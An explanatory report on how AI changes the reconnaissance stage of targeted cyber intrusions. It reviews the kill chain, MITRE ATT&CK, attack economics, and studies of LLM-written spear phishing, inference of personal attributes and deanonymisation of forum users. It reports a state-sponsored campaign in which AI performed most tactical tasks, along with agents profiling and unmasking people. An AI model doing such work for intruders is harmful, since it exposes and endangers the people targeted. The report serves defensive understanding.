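# AI, automation and the reconnaissance stage of targeted cyber intrusions

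## What is reconnaissance in a targeted intrusion?

In computer security, reconnaissance is the gathering of information about a target before trying to enter its systems. An intruder at this stage might read a company's website, work out who runs its finance department, look up the internet addresses registered in its name, or send traffic to its servers to see which ones respond. All of this happens before any break-in, and a journalist or recruiter might do much of it as part of their normal work.

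How much reconnaissance an intruder needs depends on how they chose the victim. In a targeted intrusion, the intruder picks an organisation for who it is or what it holds, then looks for a way in. An opportunistic intruder starts with a known weakness and breaks into whichever organisation has it. According to F5's *Targets of Opportunity*, the telecoms company Verizon found in its 2013 report on data breaches that attackers had selected 75% of victims for a weakness they already knew how to exploit. The figure is old, rests on 621 confirmed breaches and excludes any undetected espionage, so it is only a rough guide to how common opportunistic intrusions are.

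Targeted intrusions are the usual work of state-sponsored groups, which are teams of intruders that work for a government or take direction from one. Security people often call such a group an "advanced persistent threat", or APT. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) applied the term to trained and well-funded adversaries who spend years pursuing sensitive economic, proprietary or national security information. It contrasted their "manually operated" intrusions with viruses and worms, which spread by themselves. *Understanding Targeted Attacks*, by the security company Trend Micro, similarly described a targeted attack as one that usually concerns a single organisation, sometimes only a handful of its employees, and is "not automated, opportunistic or indiscriminate".

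Both descriptions combine the intruder's choice of victim with work done by hand. The two went together because studying one organisation closely took human time, but they are separable in principle, since choosing a victim doesn't require a person to do the studying.

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write, code and answer questions. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can act over many steps. Many developers keep their models on their own servers, where they can monitor how customers use them, but anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. Researchers studying how useful AI is to intruders try to measure uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it. They also test AI agents in cyber ranges, which are isolated imitation networks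 built for tests and training.

### The kill chain

Reconnaissance is recognised as the first stage of an intrusion largely because of Hutchins and colleagues, who worked at the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin. They borrowed the "kill chain" from US military doctrine, which breaks the targeting of an enemy into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Their version for computer intrusions has seven stages.

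1. **Reconnaissance:** the intruder researches, identifies and selects targets.
2. **Weaponisation:** the intruder prepares a malicious file, often by hiding code inside an ordinary-looking document.
3. **Delivery:** the file reaches the target. Between 2004 and 2010 Lockheed Martin's team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB drives.
4. **Exploitation:** the code runs, through a flaw in software or a mistake by a user.
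5. **Installation:** the code installs a program that keeps the intruder's access open.
6. **Command and control:** that program contacts a server, through which the intruder steers it, typically by hand.
7. **Actions on objectives:** the intruder does what they came to do, which is usually to copy data.

The model is a tool for defenders. An intruder has to get through every stage, so a defender can stop the attempt by blocking any one of them. Hutchins and colleagues write that "just one mitigation breaks the chain". They concluded that intruders of this kind have no inherent advantage over defenders, contrary to the conventional wisdom of the time.

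Their main example dates from March 2009. On 3 March Lockheed Martin's incident team caught an email to five users, all of whom had received similar malicious messages before. The sender posed as a real employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The attachment would have installed a backdoor while displaying a harmless form copied exactly from the institute's website. A similar email about a missile defence conference arrived the next day, again with a document copied from the institute's site. On 23 March the same adversary sent an email with the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup" to a new list of recipients. Its attachment exploited a flaw that neither the defenders nor the software's maker yet knew about. The team stopped that email too, because the intruders had reused an internet address and the same backdoor.

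The March case supports the claim about the chain, but it covers only three attempts by one adversary and was chosen to illustrate the paper's method. It also shows how investigators can learn about reconnaissance without observing it. Lockheed Martin's analysts inferred it from the recipient list and the copied documents, which came from a website the company did not own.

The model has weaknesses. Stopping one attempt does not stop a campaign because, as Hutchins and colleagues stress, these groups try again and adjust each time. The model also gives defenders few options against reconnaissance, its first stage. The paper's table of defensive measures has two entries for reconnaissance and five for command and control.

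Others have since revised the stages but kept reconnaissance first. According to Verdict, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses a simplified chain of four stages: survey, delivery, breach and impact.

### Reconnaissance and discovery

The other common reference is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that analysts have seen intruders use. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it. A tactic is the intruder's goal at a given moment, and a technique is a way of pursuing that goal. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the main part of the October 2026 version, which covers the networks of ordinary organisations, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 178 named groups.

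MITRE used to keep preparatory behaviour in a separate collection called PRE-ATT&CK. Its *Archived Changelog* records that on 27 October 2020 it retired that collection and moved the contents into two new tactics in the main catalogue, Reconnaissance and Resource Development. Resource Development covers the accounts, servers and tools that an intruder acquires for an operation.

MITRE's *Reconnaissance* defines the tactic as gathering information an intruder can use to plan future operations, including details of the victim's organisation, infrastructure and staff. MITRE's *Discovery* describes a separate tactic, learning about a system and its internal network after entry.

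Reconnaissance before entry and discovery after it seek much of the same information. Both cover email addresses and software versions, and MITRE even includes the layout of a victim's internal network among the things an intruder may try to learn from outside. Before entry, intruders depend on what the organisation exposes to the outside and on what other people know about it. After entry, they can query its machines directly, often with tools built into the operating system, but the defender owns those machines and can monitor them.

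Practitioners sometimes call discovery inside a network "internal reconnaissance", which blurs the distinction between it and the reconnaissance done before gaining access. That distinction matters when judging evidence about AI. If someone gives an AI agent a foothold in a company's network and the agent maps the network in minutes, that demonstrates fast discovery, but it is at most indirect evidence that the agent could have shortened the weeks of study that led up to the foothold.

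### Passive collection and active probing

MITRE distinguishes active from passive reconnaissance. Active scanning means sending network traffic to the victim's systems to see how they respond. In passive collection, the intruder gathers information without contacting those systems, by reading social media, news sites and public registers of domain names, buying data from commercial or criminal sellers, or consulting services that scan the whole internet and publish the results.

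Probing is the only part of reconnaissance that touches the target's systems, so it is the only part that can show up there. The target can see little of the rest and block even less of it. MITRE notes for many passive techniques, including *Gather Victim Org Information*, that the behaviour happens outside the scope of an organisation's defences, so preventive controls do little against it.

Some cases are hard to classify. Reading the target's own website sends traffic to its server, but so does every customer's visit. Hutchins and colleagues nonetheless listed web analytics, the records of who visits which pages, as their only means of detecting reconnaissance. MITRE also counts "phishing for information" as reconnaissance. This means sending deceptive messages to get staff to reveal something useful, rather than to deliver malicious code. It doesn't involve scanning machines, but staff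 can notice and report the messages. A phishing message written for a particular person or organisation is called spear phishing, whatever its aim.

MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), an entry added in March 2026, covers a passive form of reconnaissance in which intruders ask publicly available AI services to find and summarise information about possible targets. MITRE notes that the target cannot see much of this activity. The company that runs the service holds any record of the questions.

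Probing leaves traces that the victim can count, but passive research usually comes to light only by accident, as with the copied form in 2009, or because a third party had a log. The public record therefore underrepresents passive research, and a published account of an intrusion that doesn't mention any is weak evidence that none took place.

### An intruder's account

Defenders built the kill chain, and ATT&CK is also written for defenders. Rob Joyce gave a rare public account from the attacker's side in *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), a talk at the USENIX Enigma security conference. Joyce then ran Tailored Access Operations, the unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence. He said the key to the unit's success was "knowing that network better than the people who set it up", as reported in *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking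 Unit* (Ferran, 2016) and *NSA Top Hacker* (Hackett, 2016).

According to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), the unit's staff examine a network electronically and sometimes physically during reconnaissance. They work out who the key people are, which email accounts matter and how far the network extends, and they keep watching until they find a way in. The claim to know a network better than its owners is plausible because owners can be unaware of much of what is attached to it. Joyce mentioned devices that staff bring in without permission and connections to outside systems such as heating controls. He also played down the importance of previously unknown software flaws, since persistence and focus will get an intruder into a large corporate network without one.

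The talk is limited evidence. Joyce gave no figures for how long it takes to study a target, and he spoke for an agency with good reason to leave things out. Hackett noted that the talk omitted at least one of the unit's known techniques. It is also unclear how much of this superior knowledge intruders gain before entry. Joyce said that they rarely land where they need to be and have to find their way from there, which is discovery, so they must learn some of it after they get in.

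Joyce described two kinds of effort at this stage. Intruders study the target to learn who works there and what is connected to what. They also keep probing and waiting ("we'll poke and poke and wait and wait") in the hope that the target will slip, perhaps by relaxing its security for a weekend. AI could plausibly cut the time spent on study by reading faster, but it is much less clear that it would shorten the waiting.

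### What the information is for

MITRE groups reconnaissance mostly by the kind of information and where an intruder finds it. Grouping it by what the intruder wants the information for is more useful for judging what AI changes, and there are broadly three such purposes.

One purpose of reconnaissance is choosing whom to attack, though accounts differ on whether this belongs to the stage. Hutchins and colleagues include target selection, but the six steps Joyce described, according to Ferran's report, begin after the unit has picked its target. The broader definition fits the recorded cases better, because a government may want information on a subject such as missile defence and leave its intruders to find out which organisations and employees have it. MITRE records that in Operation Dream Job, the North Korean Lazarus Group gathered information about organisations to identify specific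 targets. Another group, Nimbus Manticore, collected details about people to confirm that they worked in software or aviation.

Learning about people is a separate task. The intruder has already chosen the organisation and wants names, roles, addresses and working relationships, either to write a message that its recipient will believe or to work out whose account gives access to which systems. The emails of early March 2009 show that someone knew their recipients would find a form from an aerospace institute unremarkable. The same adversary's celebrity email three weeks later shows much less sign of such knowledge, so even a practised group does not tailor every message.

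The remaining purpose is to learn about an organisation's systems, including which servers it runs, what software they use and how they are protected. This means studying its attack surface, which is everything belonging to the organisation that an outsider can reach or observe. Outside firms, such as contractors with access to the network, may offer another way in. MITRE lists such connections twice, as information about the network and as information about the business. MITRE also records that Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies attribute to China, carried out extensive reconnaissance of organisations before entering their networks.

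Choosing targets and learning about people mostly involve judgement and reading text written for humans. Learning about systems relies much more on machine-generated data in standard formats, which ordinary software can collect and sort without interpreting its meaning.

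## What was automated before language models?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, intruders could already collect a great deal of information about an organisation cheaply and automatically. People still had to work out what it meant, and the cost of their labour helps explain why so few organisations attracted a targeted intrusion.

### Scanning the whole internet

Every device on the internet has a numerical address, and the services it runs listen on numbered channels, or ports, which a scanner can check from outside. Scanning the whole public internet with standard tools such as Nmap used to take weeks or require many machines.

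In *ZMap*, Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) presented a scanner that could check one port on every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, in about 44 minutes. They ran it from a single entry-level server on an ordinary office connection at the University of Michigan. It was more than 1,300 times faster than Nmap's most aggressive default settings, and they estimated that one pass found about 98% of the devices listening at that moment. A year later, *Zippier ZMap*, by Adrian, Durumeric and colleagues, described scanning at 10 gigabits per second, ten times the capacity of the original connection.

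ZMap was a research tool that its makers used to track the spread of encrypted web connections and to look for wrongly issued security certificates. In one scan they found 3.4 million devices with known vulnerabilities, and they warned that attackers scanning at the same speed could exploit a new flaw widely within hours of its discovery. They also noted that attackers had been able to scan on this scale before researchers could, because attackers were willing to use stolen network access.

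Shodan, which opened in 2009, and Censys, which members of the ZMap team launched in 2015, are public search engines for connected devices. They scan the internet continually and let users search the results, so an intruder can passively collect information that once required active probing.

A list of vulnerable devices may be most of the research an opportunistic intruder needs, but it is much less useful for a targeted intrusion. A scan can show that a machine at some address runs a certain program. Someone still has to work out whether the machine belongs to the target and whether it gives access to anything valuable.

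### Buying information about people

Personal information also became a commodity. Data brokers compile profiles of individuals from sources such as public registers, purchase records and phone apps, then sell them, largely to advertisers. Some governments now limit sales of this data abroad. Criminals also trade stolen records. *Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, noted that many tools already existed for searching social media and databases of stolen logins, and that sophisticated intruders probably knew how to use them.

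A purchased profile might give someone's employer, home address and phone number. It is less likely to show which of a company's 5,000 employees works on the project a foreign government cares about, or whose messages that employee would trust. Someone had to work that out from sources such as job titles, conference programmes and old news stories, and repeat the work for each organisation.

### Why most people were not worth the effort

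In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley explained the consequences of this kind of cost. He asked why only a small fraction of the internet's nearly two billion users seemed to come to harm each year, even though many neglected basic security.

His answer starts by distinguishing scalable attacks from non-scalable ones. The cost of a scalable attack barely depends on how many people it reaches. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), a report of Herley's talk on the paper, gives the example of phishing, where sending ten million emails costs little more than sending five million. A non-scalable attack takes effort for every victim, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much.

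For both scalable and non-scalable attacks, the attacker's reward is *N × Y × V*, where *N* is the number of people attacked, *Y* is the share of attempts that succeed and *V* is the average value of a success. Doubling *N* doubles the reward. It also doubles the cost of a non-scalable attack but raises the cost of a scalable one by less, which is why the profits of mass attacks grow so quickly.

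Herley illustrated the gap with a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour on each victim, with that time valued at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people. The spammer reached roughly 900,000 times as many.

A better success rate can't close a gap that large. Herley cited an experiment in which generic phishing emails succeeded 16% of the time and personalised ones 72%, a 4.5-fold improvement. For the spam campaign, that improvement would have justified spending less than $0.00002 extra per email, so any personalisation had to be entirely automatic.

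The remaining option is to pick victims who are worth more. An attacker who reaches 10,000 times fewer people, but chooses people worth 1,000 times as much, still needs ten times the success rate to earn the same amount. This works only if a few people hold much of the value and the attacker can identify them. Such concentration is common. According to the abstract of *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Identifying valuable targets is harder, because finding out what someone holds takes work. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), also from Microsoft, argues that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

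Herley was writing about attackers who want money, mostly from individuals. A state-sponsored group doesn't have to make a profit, and its government may badly want a document that no criminal could sell. But the group has a limited number of skilled staff, and a month spent studying one ministry leaves them less time for others. It therefore also has to choose targets by their value, even if that value isn't financial.

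A reading group in Dresden discussed Herley's paper in June 2010, and one of its closing questions was whether attackers could make non-scalable attacks scalable.

### What happens when the cost per target falls

An invented example illustrates the effect. An intruder can choose among 10,000 organisations and succeeds against one in ten of those it tries, so an attempt is worthwhile only if the target holds something worth more than ten times what the attempt costs. Value is concentrated, with ten organisations holding something worth at least $1 million, 100 at least $100,000, 1,000 at least $10,000, and all 10,000 at least $1,000.

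| Cost per target | Value needed to break even | Organisations at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 10 |
| $10,000 | $100,000 | 100 |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 1,000 |
| $100 | $1,000 | 10,000 |

The ten most valuable organisations need protection however much an attack costs. The fall in cost matters most to less valuable organisations, which could previously count on being more trouble to attack than they were worth. An organisation that is now worth attacking won't necessarily be attacked, because there are only so many intruders, but it can no longer rely on being ignored.

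The tenfold steps come from the assumed distribution, and a different one would give different numbers. The table also uses a single sum for the cost of an attempt, although reconnaissance is only part of it. If a $10,000 attempt consists of $6,000 for studying the target and $4,000 for everything afterwards, making the study free would cut the cost to $4,000 and the break-even value to $40,000. On the same distribution, 250 organisations would be worth attacking instead of 100. This is a large increase, but well short of the 1,000 that would be worth attacking if the whole attempt became ten times cheaper.

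### What experts expected of AI

Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2021), in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, made one of the more systematic attempts to predict where AI would help intruders. They used MITRE ATT&CK to guide a survey of the research literature and listed 33 "offensive AI capabilities", including machine learning tools for translating foreign documents, picking out relevant ones and linking one person's accounts across social media. So researchers had begun to automate interpretation before ChatGPT, but typically with a separate tool for each task.

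They then asked 204 questions of 22 experts, half from universities and half from companies and government agencies. The experts thought AI would help attackers considerably in ATT&CK's first three tactics: reconnaissance, resource development and initial access. They also thought defenders could do little with AI to prevent reconnaissance, apart from countering a few kinds of deception. The academics ranked the mining of public information fifth among all the threats, but it wasn't in the other half's top ten.

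The panel was small, and some of its members worked at the same universities as the researchers surveying them. Mirsky and colleagues put the margin of error at about 20%, but that calculation is valid only for a random sample, which this was not. In the journal version, Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 35 participants, counted 32 capabilities and came to the same view about the early stages.

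The forecast has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Mirsky and colleagues expected AI incidents to increase in the near future "only at the front and back" of an attack. They reasoned that an intruder could train and test a model on public data before entry, but knew too little about the victim's internal network to prepare a model for it. The 2023 version, whose manuscript is dated 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, added that AI was not mature enough to produce agents that could attack without human supervision. Both arguments were based on models trained for a particular job. A general-purpose language model is already trained and can attempt tasks in a system it has never encountered, which removes much of the reason to expect that AI would not be used in the middle of an attack.

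Hamin and Scott took up the question again in February 2024, this time for generative AI. They condensed ATT&CK into five phases and asked, for each, whether current systems could improve the work of sophisticated intruders and whether they could help less skilled ones take part or do more. They split the gaining-access phase into deceiving people and finding software flaws.

| Stage | Helps sophisticated intruders? | Helps less skilled intruders? |
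|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Maybe | Yes |
| Deceiving people to gain access | Yes | Yes |
| Finding software flaws to gain access | No, but likely to improve | No |
| Gaining privileges and moving through the network | No | Maybe |
| Achieving the final aim, such as theft | No | Maybe |
| Evading defences | No, but likely to improve | No |

Hamin and Scott's "maybe" for reconnaissance was based on how much automation already existed. Scanners did the active probing well, so an experienced intruder had little reason to replace them with AI. For passive research, a language model with internet access might be slightly faster than a person with a search engine, but it would not reach any information the person couldn't. Less skilled intruders stood to gain more, because they tend to be short of time and could use the time saved to target more organisations. Hamin and Scott rated the risk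 from further improvement at this stage as high in likelihood and low in impact. They left open whether language models could find insights in large collections of data that human readers and keyword searches would miss. If so, they thought sophisticated groups might benefit more.

Hamin and Scott based those answers mostly on other people's research. They also ran an experiment in June 2023, in which four people, three of them with no coding experience, tried to solve hacking puzzles with either ChatGPT or Google, but it didn't involve researching a real organisation. They criticised a 2023 test in which ChatGPT answered questions about an organisation's website, because nobody had checked whether the answers were true.

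### Which expectations events overtook

The answer of "no" for finding software flaws changed in less than a year. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stated that AI systems had found and exploited vulnerabilities in real open-source projects on their own, and that AI had helped find and fix a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

Expectations about AI's autonomy proved wrong a little later. Hamin and Scott had found no evidence that language models could complete several phases of an attack without human intervention, though they thought that even unreliable agents might be good enough for reconnaissance, where mistakes matter little. In July 2024, *Threat assessment* (2024), from Denmark's Centre for Cyber Security, stated that generative AI "cannot plan and launch cyber attacks independently". In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic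 disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which, according to SOCRadar's *AI Across the Attack Chain From Recon to Execution* (2026), AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical tasks. Academic work had been moving in the same direction. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) revisited the 2021 list and judged that research now covered several of its automation capabilities well, including choosing the next machine to attack inside a network.

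The prediction that AI would be useful early in an intrusion has held up better. In January 2025 Google reported on how government-backed groups had used its Gemini assistant. According to SiliconANGLE's summary (2025), the groups mainly used it for common tasks such as reconnaissance, vulnerability research and writing content, and it sped up routine work without giving them new kinds of attack. Google could only see their activity on its own service, so the report can't cover any use of open-weight models on the groups' own machines.

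## How well can AI profile people from public information?

Researchers have tested what AI can infer about individuals more thoroughly than in the 2023 test that Hamin and Scott criticised. Some sent people messages based on AI-built profiles and counted the clicks. Others gave models text without the author's name and compared the models' guesses with known answers.

### Personalised phishing

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on whether an AI system could research a person and write them a phishing email as well as an expert could. The researchers recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists, offered them a $5 gift card and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each volunteer gave an affiliation and a field of work. The researchers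 then randomly split them into four groups of about 25.

In the control group, which received an adapted spam email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for both an expert's email and fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending. The same figures appear in a journal article, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). Because the groups were small, the margin of error on each of the three higher rates is about 20 percentage points. The AI emails clearly did better than the spam email, but the experiment could not have detected a moderate difference between the AI and the expert.

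The experiment didn't compare machine profiling with human profiling, because the expert wrote one email about interdisciplinary research posts for the whole group, while the AI wrote to each person from an individual profile. If anything, the tie suggests that detailed profiles added little for this audience, since an email aimed at students and researchers in general got 54% of them to click. Heiding and colleagues thought a single email would do worse with a larger and more varied group.

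The researchers graded the profiles themselves and judged 88% to be accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little information, and 4% described somebody else. The volunteers had supplied their affiliation and field, which helped the system find the right person even when the name was common.

The clearest result is that automation cut the cost of this work. When the researchers did it by hand for four people, they spent about 23 minutes researching each person and another 10 writing the email. The automated version cost about four cents per email. That is still about 2,000 times what Herley's spam campaign could have afforded to spend on personalising a message, but far less than the cost of half an hour of a skilled person's time.

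*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, which had much lower click rates. The subjects were 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, who had not volunteered or filled in a form. The emails were part of the university's compulsory phishing training. Using only the employees' email addresses as a starting point, the researchers found public information about 4,010 of them.

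| Type of email | 101 volunteers | 7,741 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.7% (AI-written), 4.1% (human-written) |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |
| Written by an expert | 54% (one email for the whole group) | 24.2% (one email per person) |

The two sets of rates are not directly comparable. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, whereas the volunteers expected marketing. Czybik and colleagues also used small open-weight models, partly because the university's privacy rules prohibited sending staff data to outside services.

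Their comparison with a human is the fairer of the two. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, using the same public information as the AI, and 24 of the 99 delivered emails drew a click. The human did more than twice as well as the AI at turning that information into a convincing message. However, only one person wrote the human emails, and newer or larger models might narrow the gap. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, but the researchers didn't measure whether those profiles would have led to more clicks.

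Czybik and colleagues write that AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate. This probably overstates the effect, because everyone who received a personalised email had public information online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information. Click rates in subgroups of these people ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, averaging about 6%. Compared with that average, personalisation came closer to doubling the click rate.

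More information didn't help the AI either. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of AI-personalised emails into thirds by the length of their profiles. The click rate was 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle third and about 6% for the longest, which was hardly better than the rate for generic emails sent to similar people. The researchers attribute the drop to the models paraphrasing long profiles until the specific details disappeared. Their measurements support this only weakly, since a median of 17% of the words in the longest profiles reappeared in the emails, compared with 18% for the others. People with a large public presence may also be warier of flattering invitations from strangers.

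### Inferring facts from what people write

A profile can also include facts that its subject never stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an invented comment about getting stuck at a junction while waiting to make a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

To measure how well AI can profile people, researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 users of Reddit, a large discussion site, and had nine models guess eight attributes of each user. GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that was right 85.5% of the time and the right answer among its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. It cost roughly a hundredth as much as human readers and took roughly a 240th of the time.

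| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The average overstates how accurately AI can infer the details that matter for targeting a workplace, because sex was both the easiest attribute to infer and the one with the most examples. Occupation matters more for deciding whom to approach in an organisation, and accuracy there was 71.6% on fewer than 80 examples.

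"Correct" here means that GPT-4 agreed with the researchers, who labelled the users after reading their comments and didn't check the labels with the users. That agreement is impressive because the labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine, while GPT-4 could do neither. But the test couldn't reveal mistakes that the labellers and the model shared. It also left out everything the labellers couldn't work out. Eight attributes for 520 people makes 4,160 possible facts, and the labellers were reasonably sure of only 1,066, about a quarter. The 85.5% applies to that quarter, in forums the researchers had chosen because people were likely to reveal personal details there.

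After Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to delete place names and other obvious clues from the comments, GPT-4 still got the commenters' locations right about 55% of the time. It inferred them from dialect and local habits.

### Linking anonymous accounts to people

Someone who is careful under their own name may be much less careful under a pseudonym. Tests of whether AI can connect the two usually report precision and recall.

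Kim's *When LLMs Go Online* reports that AI agents collected personal details with a precision of up to 95.9%. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct, so this figure doesn't show how many details the agents missed. Recall measures that, as the share of everything there was to find that the system correctly found. Suppose 100 employees each have an anonymous account on some forum, and a system names an account for 50 of them, gets 45 right and gives no answer for the rest. Its precision is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and its recall is 45 out of 100, or 45%. A precision figure means little alone, because a system can usually raise its precision by answering only when it is confident, which makes it miss more people.

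*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent with web access could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The users had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles, but the researchers removed those links and other direct identifiers before the test. The agent identified 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

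A second experiment is more relevant to an intruder who already has a list of staff. The system was given 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With its confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found the correct account for 45.1% of the profiles. An adaptation of the best-known older method, developed in 2008 to identify Netflix users from their film ratings, found the correct account for 0.1%.

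The same approach did far worse on people who had revealed less. Lermen and colleagues took Reddit users who discussed films in several forums and treated each user's posts in different forums as if they came from separate people. At 99% precision, the system reconnected only 2.8% of them. At 90% precision, it reconnected 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

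Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their Hacker News users were much easier to identify than most people with pseudonyms, because someone who links to their LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide. They argue that this inflates recall but shouldn't make wrong guesses any less common than they would be elsewhere. Even if that is right, precision can still collapse when many of the people searched for have no account to find. They give a formula for this:

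*precision = πR ÷ (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)*

Here *π* is the share of people who have an account to find, and *R* is recall. *M* is the share of those people whom the system matches to the wrong account, and *F* is the share of people without an account for whom it names one anyway. In the example above, *π* was 1, *R* was 45% and *M* was 5%. If we add 900 employees who have no anonymous account, and the system names one for 5% of them, it gives 45 more wrong answers. It still finds 45 accounts, but out of 95 answers instead of 50, so its precision falls from 90% to 47%.

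When few people have a match, a system can maintain precision by using a higher confidence threshold for answering. Lermen and colleagues estimated that their system could keep precision at 90% even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, but that recall would then drop to about 9%.

Later work has mostly confirmed that AI agents can do this kind of matching, but their success depends a lot on the model and the material. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) returned to the Netflix data and tested whether agents could use a few inexact film ratings to find the matching record among 1,000 anonymous ones. With two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53.3%, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the older method, which dates from 2008. With four ratings, GPT-5 reached 94.8% and Claude 4.5 97.3%, slightly above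 the older method's 90.5% to 91.8%. With eight, both models and the older method were right at least 97% of the time. The only large gain over the older method was therefore GPT-5's result with two ratings.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on 822 synthetic interviews, each based on public facts about a real person. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47–48% of cases. Many of the models' guesses were wrong, but their confidence was a fairly good indicator of which ones. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, counting only high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

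Wen and Li also tried 1,250 real interviews, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. They could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Lermen and colleagues had used 125 of the same interviews, all with scientists, and believed they had identified nine, or about 7%. Both figures may be too low, because there is no answer key and correct guesses that nobody can confirm don't count, but they are far below 47%. The synthetic interviews were based on people who had hosted public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. Three of the models could name between 15% and 28% of them without searching the web. The lower figures from the real interviews are probably the better guide for ordinary people who have said little about themselves.

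### From test subjects to real targets

State-sponsored groups are often interested in officials, engineers and executives, some of whom have been trained to handle such approaches. Nobody has published a comparable test on people like that. According to Czybik and colleagues, Hazell came closest in 2023 by generating personalised emails for more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, but never sent them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes the usual obstacle, which is that testing such messages on their intended targets raises serious ethical concerns. Its experiment instead asked participants to rate how suspicious the emails looked. Such ratings can show that a message is plausible, but not whether someone would trust it while busy at work.

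The experiments also tested only part of what an intruder wants to know about people. They covered attributes such as age and occupation, the identity behind an account, and whether someone clicked a link. None measured whether AI can identify who in an organisation has access to a particular system, or whose messages an employee would trust. Some of the profiles that Heiding and colleagues collected listed the person's co-workers, but the researchers graded each profile as a whole, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how reliable those lists were.

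A click also doesn't always lead to an intrusion. The person may close the page without entering a password, or the organisation's defences may stop the next step. Heiding and colleagues had no data on how often this happens. To estimate profits, they used online marketing figures for how often a click leads to a sale, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9% with a median of 2.35%. At the median, a 54% click rate would mean about one success per 80 emails. Their widely quoted estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on these figures, and there is no particular reason to expect phishing clicks to lead to stolen passwords as often as marketing clicks lead to sales. Even a low rate may be enough for an intruder who needs only one foothold in a large organisation.

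Errors also add up across a profile. If each inferred fact has an 85.5% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a profile of five facts will be entirely correct only 46% of the time. In practice, errors tend to cluster, especially when a system confuses two people with similar names, as Czybik and colleagues occasionally saw. A criminal writing to thousands of people can ignore a 4% rate of mistaken identity. It matters more to a group targeting one particular official, because a message full of someone else's details may put that official on guard.

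## How well does AI perform in tests of intrusion work?

The profiling experiments tested how well AI can study people. Many other tests measure what it can do to computer systems, and most of them start after reconnaissance ends. They are still relevant because an agent has to learn about a network to get through it, which takes some of the same skills as studying a target from outside. They also bear on how hard an intrusion would still be if reconnaissance took no effort.

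### What each kind of test can show

The simplest tests are puzzles called "capture the flag" challenges. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or machine, and an agent passes by retrieving it. Marking is easy because a plausible but wrong answer won't match the flag.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its suite of 96 short tasks by the human experience they require. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, "apprentice" tasks correspond to roughly one to three years in cybersecurity, "practitioner" tasks to three to ten, and "expert" tasks to more than ten. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s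 cyber capabilities*.

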